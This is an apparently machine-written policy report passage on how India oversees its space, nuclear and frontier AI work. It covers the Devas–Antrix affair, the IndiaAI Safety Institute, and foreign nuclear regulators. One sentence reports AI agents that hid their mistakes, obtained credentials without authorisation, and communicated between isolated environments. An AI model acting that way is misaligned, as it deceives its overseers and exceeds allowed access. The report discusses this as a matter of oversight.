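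Nair had led ISRO when it sent its first probe to the Moon. He said that the government had condemned him without a hearing, and he accused Radhakrishnan of misleading it. Roddam Narasimha, an aerospace scientist who had served on the first official review of the deal, resigned from the Space Commission over the treatment of the four. The Central Bureau of Investigation, the national police agency for such cases, later brought criminal charges over the deal against Nair and others. Nair denies wrongdoing. His complaint about procedure was fair, because the government punished him on the basis of an internal report. But it does not refute the documentary evidence about the Cabinet note, which the department did not contest.

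The Prime Minister's department had been even less able to protect its staff in 1994. That autumn the police in Kerala arrested two women from the Maldives and two senior ISRO engineers, Nambi Narayanan and D. Sasikumaran, on suspicion of passing rocket secrets to Pakistan. Narayanan ran ISRO's work on cryogenic engines. He spent 50 days in custody and says his interrogators, who included officers of the central government's Intelligence Bureau, beat him.

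The story made little sense, since ISRO had only just begun to develop its own cryogenic engine and had few secrets to sell. The Central Bureau of Investigation took over the case within weeks, and in 1996 it reported that the allegations were false. A court discharged the accused. The Kerala government tried to reopen the case until the Supreme Court stopped it in 1998. In September 2018 the Supreme Court held that Narayanan's arrest had been unnecessary, awarded him five million rupees and set up a committee to examine the police officers' conduct.

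P. V. Narasimha Rao was both Prime Minister and minister for space when the police arrested the engineers. A Prime Minister ought not to stop a police investigation of his own department, so it may be to his credit that he did not. But direct access to him did not get the engineers a quick technical assessment of the charges, which might have ended the matter in days. The department's insulation kept outsiders from supervising it but did not protect its staff from the police.

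### Three awards and a finding of fraud

Devas took Antrix to arbitration in 2011. On 14 September 2015 a tribunal of the International Chamber of Commerce decided that Antrix had wrongfully repudiated the contract, and awarded Devas 562.5 million dollars. Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a separate claim against India under an investment treaty. According to Thyagarajan, in *UK Court of Appeal rejects Devas investors' plea to enforce €195 million*, that tribunal accepted in 2016 that India's essential security interests covered 60 per cent of the decision to annul the contract, but found that India had still treated the investors unfairly. In a third case, described in an American appeal ruling (Katsas, 2025), Deutsche Telekom won nearly 100 million dollars from India.

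The state then changed its approach, and in January 2021 Antrix asked the government for permission to have Devas wound up as a fraudulent company. A company law tribunal ordered the winding-up that May, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2022. In *Devas Multimedia Private Ltd. v. Antrix Corporation Ltd*, Ramasubramanian (2022) found that Devas had offered a service and a technology that did not exist, and had moved most of its foreign investment out of India. He concluded that the contract and the awards were "infected with the poison of fraud" (as reproduced by SCC Online). The Delhi High Court set aside the 2015 award later in 2022, and the decision became final in October 2023.

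Devas says that the state cancelled a valid contract, lost the arbitration, and only then alleged fraud. The order of events supports this. Antrix cited a policy decision about spectrum when it ended the contract in 2011, and it asked to wind up Devas more than five years after losing the arbitration. A liquidator then took control of Devas, which held the award, so the state had in effect removed its opponent from the case. Devas's shareholders and its American subsidiary had to continue the case without it. When Devas argued that Antrix's real motive was to escape the award, the court replied that the motive of a victim of fraud does not matter.

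The government had suspected wrongdoing since at least February 2011, when the home ministry wrote of "collusive behaviour" between Devas and some ISRO employees. By January 2012 an interim official report had listed many breaches of company law by Devas. It remains hard to explain why the government took another nine years to seek a winding-up. The Supreme Court's finding is also hard to reconcile with the audit. The court treated Antrix as the victim, yet Antrix's own chairman had authorised the contract and sent the Cabinet a note that hid it. Both accounts may be right, since a company's officers can help someone else to cheat it, but in that case the deception succeeded because nobody inside the department was checking.

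Not all foreign courts have treated the Indian finding as final. A US court confirmed the 2015 award and entered a judgment of $1.3 billion, including interest, according to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the day* (2025). An appeals court reversed it in 2023 because Antrix had too little connection with the United States. On 5 June 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law required no connection beyond what its exceptions to state immunity already require. The Court did not decide whether Devas had committed fraud.

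On 12 August 2026, in *Devas Multimedia Private Limited v. Antrix Corp. Ltd*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the confirmation of the award. It left it to the trial court to decide whether the Indian ruling that set the award aside should now prevent its enforcement. It also held that Devas's American subsidiary could pursue Antrix's assets in Virginia but that the Mauritian shareholders could not. In England, the Court of Appeal has refused to enforce the shareholders' own treaty award because India had not given up its immunity there.

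Devas's lawyers, Baker Botts, value the main award at more than two billion dollars, about eight times what Devas would have paid over the lease. Antrix may never pay it. ISRO launched both satellites for government use, in 2015 and 2018, and lost contact with the second within days.

### Does IN-SPACe cure the conflict?

In June 2020 the Cabinet approved a new body to authorise space activities, the Indian National Space Promotion and Authorisation Centre (IN-SPACe). Its first chairman, Pawan Goenka, came from the car industry rather than ISRO. In November 2022 a private Indian company launched a rocket for the first time, with IN-SPACe's authorisation.

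The Indian Space Policy of April 2023 separated several of the jobs that Nair had combined. ISRO is to concentrate on research and new technology. NewSpace India Limited, a state company founded in 2019, sells launches and satellite services. IN-SPACe authorises satellites and launches, and makes formally binding decisions on how ISRO must share its facilities with private companies.

A proposal like the one from Forge Advisors would now be harder to get approved. The company would apply to IN-SPACe, where officials from other ministries help to examine applications, so the seller of the satellite capacity would no longer be the only part of the government that knew about the proposal. Other companies could also apply on the same published terms. Since 2023, India's telecommunications law has allowed the government to assign satellite spectrum without an auction, which makes a fair procedure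 for choosing among applicants more important.

IN-SPACe, the Indian National Space Promotion and Authorisation Centre, belongs to the Department of Space and gets its budget through it, and many of its technical staff come from ISRO. It has a conflict of interest because it both promotes and regulates private space companies. Its authority comes from a Cabinet decision and a policy, much as the nuclear regulator's came from an executive order until 2025. The government published a draft Space Activities Bill in November 2017, but Parliament has still not passed a space law, so the government can change IN-SPACe's powers or abolish it without asking Parliament.

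Having an outside chairman and several ministries represented on the board is a real improvement for private companies. But the chairman is less well placed to challenge ISRO, because his department's secretary also chairs ISRO. If ISRO refused to let a start-up use a test stand and IN-SPACe ordered ISRO to allow it, the dispute could easily go to that secretary.

IN-SPACe would also do little to prevent a repeat of the most serious failure in the Devas affair, when misleading information reached the Cabinet and the Space Commission. The secretary still prepares the department's proposals to the Cabinet and chairs the commission that examines them. V. Narayanan holds both posts today, along with the chairmanship of ISRO, fourteen years after the auditors advised the government to separate them.

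## What must a country that imports frontier AI be able to oversee?

The people who build India's rockets and reactors usually work for the government, so the Prime Minister can order them to explain a failure. The government has no such authority over frontier AI, because foreign companies train the most capable models. Their engineers, computers and unpublished test results are mostly beyond the reach of Indian officials. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes India as mainly using models built elsewhere, though it is also building its own.

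Overseeing imported AI involves at least six tasks, and they don't all need the same things.

| Task | Skill | Legal power | Confidential access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing foreign models | Engineers who can find out what a model is able to do, and specialists in fields such as hacking | To require tests before a company sells a model in India | Versions without the usual safety filters, preferably before release |
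| Learning of incidents | Investigators who can reconstruct events from computer logs | To make companies report, and to protect people who do | Logs, and intelligence about attacks |
| Judging developers' claims | People who have run similar tests themselves | To demand documents and punish false statements | Unpublished results and details of the method |
| Setting conditions on use in critical sectors | Knowledge of banking, health or power, with some knowledge of AI | Licences that a regulator can restrict or withdraw | Details of firms' systems and their contracts with AI suppliers |
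| Checking models trained in India | Engineers as good as the developer's, but independent of it | To inspect the developer and stop a release | Training records and the model itself |
| Speaking in international talks | Diplomats with technical advisers | Authority to make commitments and carry them out | Other governments' findings |

India can set conditions on AI use and check models trained in India under its own law. To oversee anything else, it needs some cooperation from foreign companies or governments.

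### Who is in charge of AI in India

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI. A committee it set up in July 2025 wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry published that November. The guidelines make MeitY responsible for both the adoption and the regulation of AI, so it has to promote the technology while advising on the rules. This is a milder version of the promoter-regulator conflict in nuclear safety. MeitY doesn't build frontier models, but it subsidises Indian developers and wants businesses to use more AI.

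The committee thought India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. It wanted existing regulators to govern the uses of AI, not the underlying technology, under existing laws such as those on data protection and consumer rights. Companies would also make voluntary commitments. One of the committee's seven principles, "innovation over restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution, all else being equal.

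The committee also proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. Its suggested members included the home and foreign ministries, the central bank, and the regulators for securities, telecommunications, competition and data protection.

The group MeitY created in April 2026 was rather different. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists ten members. MeitY's minister is the chairman and his deputy is the vice-chairman. The Principal Scientific Adviser is an ordinary member, along with the chief economic adviser, a representative of the National Security Council's secretariat and several senior civil servants. The home ministry, the foreign ministry and the regulators are not members. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that leaving out the regulators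 has raised doubts about how comprehensive the new arrangement is.

The group benefits from having a minister as chair, because he can take disputes to the Cabinet. But Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, is also responsible for the railways and for information and broadcasting, so AI has to compete for his attention, much as space did for Indira Gandhi's. Under its terms of reference, the group is to coordinate ministries, study risks and gaps in the law, and issue guidelines. It also has to plan the deployment of AI over the next decade and sort uses into ones to deploy, pilot or defer. The terms don't entitle it to demand documents from a company or stop the sale of a model.

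A Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the AI group. S. Krishnan heads the lead ministry, MeitY, as its secretary, convenes the group that coordinates it with other ministries, and chairs the committee. This is less extreme than G. Madhavan Nair's five posts in the space programme, and the group's other members have their own advisers. The committee includes academics, such as Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and representatives of three industry associations. The associations' member firms know how Indian companies use AI, but many have a commercial interest in light rules.

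### An institute made of cells

The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is responsible for the technical work. Its duties under the guidelines include testing AI systems for risks, drafting standards, advising regulators, forecasting AI's effects on jobs and competition, and representing India abroad.

The institute follows a hub-and-spoke design. According to IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the government's AI programme, each partner institution sets up a dedicated cell, and the institute divides the work among the cells. This gives it quick access to people a ministry could not easily recruit, but it may make confidential work harder. A developer willing to show an unreleased model to one secure government laboratory might refuse to show it to a network of universities. People who also teach and publish may not have months to spend on one model.

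The institute has no binding powers, by design. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* reports that participants in a discussion of the planned body agreed that, unlike the European Union's AI Office, it should not regulate. Some thought a purely advisory body would win companies' trust more easily. They may be right, because an engineer will probably talk more freely to a tester who cannot impose a fine. But if a company declines to be tested, the institute can do nothing about it.

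India's AI safety institute has a thin public record. IndiaAI has chosen five safety projects from more than 400 proposals, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. They cover subjects such as deepfake detection, bias audits and security tests for generative AI. These projects should produce useful tools, but building tools is different from examining a particular model and reporting what it can do. As far as is publicly known, the institute has neither published a safety evaluation of a leading foreign model nor disclosed its staff size. In October 2026, 21 months after the institute was announced, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*.

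The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, whose total allocation of 103.7 billion rupees is less than the Department of Space gets in a single year. Safety is only one of the things the mission pays for, and much of its effort has gone into computing. It has brought in over 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and lets Indian developers use them at a subsidised price. Testing models also requires some of these chips, but a chip shortage is not what keeps India from examining the best foreign models.

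### Getting to test a foreign model

To test a model, evaluators give it a set of tasks, run each one many times and count the successes. Anyone with a subscription can do some of this testing, such as checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Tamil than in English, or rates otherwise identical job applications differently when one has a surname associated with a lower caste. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing firm AiEnsured, told Business Standard that tests for India should cover its languages, regional accents, castes and religions. Foreign developers are unlikely to do this well on their own, so Indian testers would provide checks that nobody else does.

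Testing for dangerous abilities is much harder. Suppose the institute wants to know whether a model could help someone break into the control system of a power grid. The version on sale will probably refuse, so the institute can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is following safety training that a determined attacker might get around. The institute needs a version without those safeguards, which only the developer can provide. It also needs experts in power systems who can judge whether the model's answers would work.

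India has some bargaining power because AI companies want its users. Nadkarni cites an OpenAI report that ranks India among the top five countries for use of the company's reasoning features per person. The number of Indians using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, quadrupled in the two weeks after the app's launch in February 2026. The government could require companies to give its testers access as a condition of selling in India. But barring a company that refused would hurt Indian businesses, which would lose its model while their foreign competitors kept it.

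In June 2026, the United States issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, its latest model, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The directive also covered a second model, Mythos 5. Neither Indian customers nor the Indian government had any say in the directive.

Indian officials responded by planning for more self-reliance. Kumar, citing The Economic Times, reports that the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think-tank, to identify gaps in India's AI strategy and wanted more data centres inside the country. In July, Krishnan drew a different lesson, that opinion had moved towards regulation. According to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he pointed out that the United States, previously the loudest opponent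 of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models.

Krishnan's example is weaker than it looks because export controls determine who may use a model, not how safe it must be. American controls could leave Indian users less protected if the tests behind them stay secret. The self-reliance plan is also limited, because data centres in India can run Indian models and models that anyone can download, but not models that owners keep on their own computers. ISRO took twenty years to develop its own cryogenic engine, and frontier models go out of date much faster than rocket engines.

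A country that loses access to a model still faces risks from it. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, warned firms about AI tools that find software flaws, naming Mythos as an example, and set up a task force on the danger. An attacker abroad who gets hold of such a tool could use it against an Indian stock exchange even if no one in India had access to it. Indian officials may therefore have to prepare for what a model can do without being able to examine it.

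### Learning of incidents

The drafting committee wanted a national database of AI incidents, fed by smaller databases that regulators or other approved bodies would run. Organisations would report their own incidents in confidence and without fear of penalties. The national database would also hold classified intelligence on AI-assisted attacks and draw on the reporting system of CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. MeitY was to do the preparatory work first and get the database working in the medium term.

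Reporting without penalties makes sense because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. But it doesn't help when an organisation prefers to keep quiet, as the Nuclear Power Corporation did about the infected computer at Kudankulam. An AI company that relies on its reputation for safety has a similar reason to delay reporting, so a regulator would need the power to require reports of at least the most serious incidents.

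It also matters what counts as an incident. The guidelines use a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which an incident must cause a specific harm, such as an injury or damage to infrastructure. The guidelines' own glossary is broader and includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. Much of what went wrong with AI agents in 2026 would fit the glossary better. In September, according to Business Standard, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which models did things like hide their mistakes, obtain credentials without authorisation, or communicate between environments that should have been isolated. Such events may be the best available warning of a serious accident, even if they hurt nobody.

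An Indian database would also miss these cases because they happened inside a foreign company. Indians learned of them because OpenAI chose to publish them. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. Indian banks use the same internet, but a government without a confidential channel to the companies or to Washington had to wait for the announcement. Such a channel requires an agency that foreign companies and governments trust to keep secrets and that knows whom to warn at home.

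### Judging what developers claim

Developers publish reports on the safety of their models. A ministry can read them for free, but it needs people who know how safety tests go wrong to judge them. Those people would ask how hard the developer tried to get the model to do the dangerous task being tested, whether the test questions had appeared in the training data, and whether the version on sale is the one the developer tested. Some of the answers are in unpublished records.

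The guidelines call for companies to publish transparency reports on the risks to people in India. Under them, a report containing sensitive or proprietary information should go to the relevant regulators in confidence. Taken literally, this rule would let a company withhold a whole report from the public because of one trade secret. It would be better to remove the secret and publish the rest, as the information commission wanted for the Kudankulam reports.

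The reports are voluntary in any case, and the government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledges that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability. The drafting committee hoped for pressure from other sources, including competitors, civil society, outside auditors, and hearings before regulators or parliamentary committees. Hearings can work, as the Estimates Committee's questioning of Vikram Sarabhai did in 1969, but Sarabhai was an Indian official. A foreign company can send its Indian sales manager, who may not know the answers.

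The government also needs advisers who don't depend on the industry. AI expertise is less concentrated than nuclear expertise, because Indian universities and software companies employ many capable people. But few of them have worked on a frontier model, and those who have probably worked for one of the companies whose claims they would be judging.

### Conditions on use

India is furthest ahead in regulating how its own firms use AI, because it already has regulators that can withdraw firms' licences. Since February 2025, stock exchanges, brokers and other firms that SEBI regulates have been responsible for any AI they use, including AI they bought. They are liable to investors for the consequences of relying on its output. A broker therefore can't escape liability by blaming a model's foreign developer when a faulty recommendation loses a client's money. This gives the broker a reason to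 test the model or buy a different one. SEBI can enforce the rule without the developer's cooperation.

Most of the other measures are only advisory. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), from the law firm AZB & Partners, lists their status at the start of July.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEBI's rules on firms' responsibility for AI | February 2025 | In force |
| MeitY's rules on AI-generated images, audio and video | February 2026 | In force |
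| Reserve Bank committee's framework for AI in finance | August 2025 | Recommendations |
| MeitY's governance guidelines | November 2025 | Advisory |
| Competition Commission's note on auditing one's own AI | March 2026 | Advisory |
| CERT-In's plan for defending against AI-assisted hacking | May 2026 | Advisory |

The binding rules deal with already familiar harms, such as bad financial advice and fake videos. Online platforms must take down unlawful content within three hours of a government or court order, and some material, including deepfakes, within two. CERT-In's advice on hacking is more ambitious, urging organisations to patch critical flaws within hours and keep an inventory of their AI systems. An electricity company that ignores this advice breaks no AI rule, although other security rules may apply.

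Regulating uses has weaknesses of its own. A bank can test a foreign model on a thousand sample loan applications, but the results may no longer hold after the developer updates the model. A regulator could require banks to repeat the tests after every update, and require suppliers, by contract, to give notice of updates. Regulators also have to know who is using which AI systems. Most of India's X-ray machines were not registered with the nuclear regulator, and AI software is much easier to install unnoticed.

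### Models trained in India

India has full legal authority over models that Indian developers train on Indian computers. It may not need a new law to oversee them, because developers who use the government's subsidised chips have to accept its terms, which could include safety tests. In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised to guarantee the use of GPUs for up to five years and to seek another 10,000 of them, so the government will be able to set such terms for some time.

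Independence is harder to secure. The IndiaAI Mission supports the development of Indian models and also includes the Safety Institute. If the institute found a serious fault in a model the mission had paid for, it would have the same conflict of interest as the nuclear regulator. The stakes are lower for now because Indian models are smaller and less capable than the leading foreign ones, so this is a convenient time to decide who may stop a release.

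BharatGen, a government-backed company, is preparing its Param2 models for wider use. In November it formed an eight-person advisory board that includes the head of the National Stock Exchange and two former deputy chiefs of the armed forces. According to Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*, the board will advise on adoption and governance but has no decision-making power. Such boards are common and there is nothing improper about this one, but it can't do the work of an outside inspector.

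### Speaking with weight abroad

The drafting committee wanted AI to be part of India's foreign policy. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and the guidelines make the Safety Institute India's representative in the international network of such institutes. Krishnan says India has exchanged notes on regulation with the European Union and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on matters such as AI infrastructure and access to computing.

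India's large population and many software engineers will get it invited to most meetings on AI, but they are less useful in technical negotiations, where governments compare test results and argue about which abilities are dangerous. A delegation with no results of its own has to accept other people's or dispute them without evidence. Governments are also more willing to share secret findings with countries that can offer something in return and protect what they receive. India's work on AI in its own languages could therefore help it more in these talks than repeating tests that American or British teams have already run.

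The negotiators also need authority at home. If India agreed to share incident reports, for example, someone would need the power to collect them from Indian companies. Neither the foreign ministry nor the regulators that could collect them belong to the AI Governance and Economic Group.

### The planned law

The government's view that India didn't need an AI law lasted less than a year. In April 2026, officials expected the new group to push for a single legal framework for all AI companies operating in India (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). In July, Krishnan said that existing laws had been enough for the first problems but that India might need dedicated legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

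On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he called safety its most important point and mentioned deepfakes as a particular danger. He also said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks and that legislation alone could not govern AI. He wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the technology itself, for instance by making software label the images it generates. Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that in the same speech he promised guaranteed GPUs and a plan to list approved companies that could bid for government AI projects.

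The techno-legal approach suits rules that a machine can check, such as whether a video carries a label. It's less suited to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because that requires someone to weigh uncertain evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper was late, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Officials have a point, since a paper drafted in October might already have needed rewriting. But there is no reason to expect AI to change more slowly next year, so a ministry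 that waits for the technology to settle may wait indefinitely. A consultation paper only asks questions, and some of the important ones, such as who should receive incident reports, don't depend on the latest model.

Indian specialists disagree about what the law should do. Padmanabhuni wants binding oversight of frontier AI now, under an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. He thinks industry bodies can agree on common benchmarks but can't hold their own members to account. Low-risk uses could stay under voluntary standards.

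Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for AI models voluntary but set binding rules for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He argues that a blanket law would burden start-ups and multinational companies' technical offices in India, although few of them train models. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system in use in India caused systemic harm.

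Mangalwedhe's plan is easier to carry out, because SEBI's rules already work this way and India has the regulators to extend them. But one of his two conditions for stricter rules is that serious harm has already happened, and neither condition covers an attack on India with a foreign model that nobody in India had deployed. Padmanabhuni's regulator could act earlier, but its strongest power would only keep an unsafe model off the Indian market, while the developer could go on selling it everywhere else. A duty to report serious incidents would burden a foreign company much less than a veto over its releases, and it would give officials some of the warning that Mangalwedhe's plan lacks.

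Both men want India to be able to test AI systems independently, and Mangalwedhe considers this more urgent than writing another set of principles. MeitY can fund and train testers while it drafts the law.

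## How have other countries arranged expert oversight?

Other governments have also had to decide where to place the few experts on a dangerous technology and whether they should answer to those who promote it. The United States, Japan and France all began with nuclear regulators that were close to the technology's promoters, and later separated them. These countries have decades of experience with the results, while the first government institutes for testing AI models date only from 2023.

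### The United States splits its commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which also made nuclear weapons, both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power. Engineers relied on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactivity after an accident. In 1967 a task force concluded that in the larger reactors then on order, a melting core might break through containment if the emergency cooling failed. The safety of these reactors therefore depended on cooling systems that had undergone little testing.

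The commission was building a test reactor in Idaho to study the problem, but it diverted money from the project to breeder reactors, according to a 2010 history published by its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments. They heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the emergency coolant away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break. The commission tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised it. At the time, its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder, and power companies wanted their licences faster.

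The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove much about one, but the commission's regulatory staff took the results seriously. In June 1971 the commission set limits that could force some plants to run at lower power. But news of the tests got out, and the secrecy damaged the commission's credibility. Public hearings on the cooling rules took 135 days and revealed that its own experts disagreed.

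Congress acted only after the oil crisis of 1973–74. Nixon wanted a single agency for energy research and quicker licensing of reactors, so the reform was not purely about safety. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, senators called the commission's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division had 1,400 of the commission's 7,439 staff and one laboratory worth $1.7 million, while the commission as a whole owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

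President Ford signed the law in October 1974. The laboratories, the weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over licensing in January 1975 with about 2,000 staff.

Most of the expertise therefore stayed with the promoter. The government's original bill would have made the regulator rely on the promoter's researchers or on contractors, but the senators insisted that it have its own research staff. Even so, it could not build laboratories, and its research could only check safety claims. Congress's audit office examined how this worked at the Idaho test reactor (Comptroller General of the United States, 1976). The NRC could design experiments and station people there, but the promoter owned the reactor and could decide whether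 the NRC's work would interfere with its own. The NRC's negotiator said this gave the promoter the advantage in all such talks. The two agencies also had no agreed procedure for settling disputes, which the auditors thought could affect the cost and timing of the NRC's research.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and India's nuclear regulator, the AERB, both relied on experts from the agencies that promoted nuclear energy. The American arrangement was awkward but better than India's, because the NRC set the questions and had its own staff to judge the answers. However, the NRC did not license most of the promoting agency's own reactors, just as the AERB does not oversee the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre.

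Separation did not prevent the worst accident in American nuclear power. In March 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission criticised both the operator and the NRC, the latter partly for concentrating on licensing new plants and being slow to learn from faults at existing ones.

In recent years the main complaint about the NRC has been that it is slow. NuScale, an American company, applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. An executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and the following month President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners. Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC began restructuring in February 2026 to comply with the order. Officials from the Department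 of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, now sit on a steering board for the reform, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*.

Acharya's *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, responded by defending the agency's autonomy but said that soaring demand for power required regulators to act faster. One of the new rules supports his case. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies applying for a commercial licence may now use test data from the Energy and War departments' demonstration reactors. They must explain how their own design or site differs. The NRC thus uses the promoter's knowledge but still judges the safety of each design itself.

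The steering board is more worrying because it involves the promoter in rewriting the regulator's rules. Participants in a Columbia University discussion, summarised in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, also feared that the NRC would lose knowledge and credibility as its staff left. Congress has not repealed the 1974 law, but a President can still weaken an independent agency considerably.

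### What the Japanese parliament found after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between regulating and promoting it during their careers. A separate commission of experts was supposed to check the agency's work.

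Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry that December, the first in the country's constitutional history. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, led ten members who could demand documents with the Diet's help. They interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from "collusion" among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

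The inquiry found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, and that the regulators had not made TEPCO prepare for it. When the expert commission considered in the early 1990s whether plants should plan for a long loss of power, it asked the power companies to draft the reasons why they need not. The regulators also knew about measures the United States had introduced after the September 2001 attacks to keep reactors cool after a catastrophic loss of equipment, but did not pass them on to the companies. The inquiry thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

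The inquiry used "collusion" to mean a habit of deferring to the industry more than a secret plot. Inspectors knew far less about the reactors than the companies did, so they tended to accept the companies' view of what was practical. Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that this let the people responsible off too lightly. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of negligence because it did not think they could have foreseen such a large tsunami, and later courts upheld the verdict. The acquittals do not contradict the inquiry's findings, because criminal guilt is a stricter test than the one the inquiry applied.

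Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the country's earlier oversight bodies in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions, and both houses of the Diet must approve their appointments. Its staff are not supposed to return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. It streams its regular meetings online. Operators must meet its latest standards even at old plants.

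Most of the first staff at Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority came from the agency that had just failed, since few other people in the country knew the work. In 2014 the authority brought most of the expertise in-house by absorbing the government's technical support organisation for nuclear safety, which had several hundred specialists. Foreign regulators who reviewed the authority in 2016 praised its independence and openness but told it to improve its inspections and attract more skilled staff.

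The new authority has been slow. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and power companies had restarted 14 of them by the end of 2024. Some of the delay came from courts, local governments and owners who chose to close old plants. But the authority took twelve years to approve one reactor, at Tomari in Hokkaido. In November 2024 it rejected another, Tsuruga 2, after a nine-year review, because it could not rule out an active fault under the building. This was its first refusal under the new standards, and the old agency had never done anything comparable.

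Political pressure can affect the authority too. After the government decided to let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting time spent shut down, the commissioners approved a matching change to the safety rules in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter said they were being rushed. It had also emerged that the authority's staff had discussed the change privately with the economy ministry before the commissioners took it up. The public could learn of these talks and watch the vote, which would have been unlikely before 2012.

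### France separates its experts, then reunites them

Until 2006, French nuclear inspectors worked in a government office that answered to the ministers for industry, the environment and health. Their technical advisers belonged to the Atomic Energy Commissariat, which developed French reactors. Parliament first moved the advisers into a public institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety (IRSN), which opened in 2002. In 2006 a law on nuclear transparency made the regulator an independent authority with five commissioners. The President chooses three of them and the heads of the two houses of Parliament choose one each, for non-renewable six-year terms. The government still signs the decrees that permit new plants, and a separate authority oversees defence installations.

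The regulator had about 500 staff, while IRSN had some 1,700 people and its own research programme. Before a large decision, the regulator sent questions to IRSN, whose engineers examined the operator's file and gave a written opinion. The commissioners then decided. They didn't have to follow the opinion, but IRSN published many of its opinions, so outsiders could see when the commissioners had not followed them.

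The French system faced a hard test at Flamanville, in Normandy, where the power company EDF was building a new type of reactor. EDF found defective welds in the main steam pipes, eight of them very hard to reach, and proposed to repair them after starting the reactor. In June 2019 the regulator told EDF to repair them first, which EDF expected to cost about 1.5 billion euros and take some three years longer. Because the state owned most of EDF, the decision imposed a heavy cost on the government that had created the regulator.

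In February 2023 President Macron's government proposed merging France's nuclear regulator, ASN, with IRSN, the institute that gave it technical advice. The government was planning at least six new reactors and argued that one organisation could review them faster. IRSN's staff went on strike, and the National Assembly voted the plan down in March. Opponents wanted engineers to be able to state their findings independently of the decision-makers, and pointed out that France's audit court had advised against a merger in 2014. The government brought the proposal back as a separate bill, which Parliament passed in 2024. The new authority, with about 2,000 staff, began work on 1 January 2025.

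The law requires the new authority to separate the people who assess a case from those who prepare the decision, but both groups now have the same employer. It is too early to know whether reviews will be faster. Reorganising 2,000 people probably slows work at first, and the government never showed that exchanges between the two bodies had caused the long delays in French projects. The merger concentrates expertise inside the regulator, as Japan did in 2014. The new body is still independent of EDF, but nobody outside it now has both the same knowledge and an official duty to comment.

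### Britain's AI Security Institute

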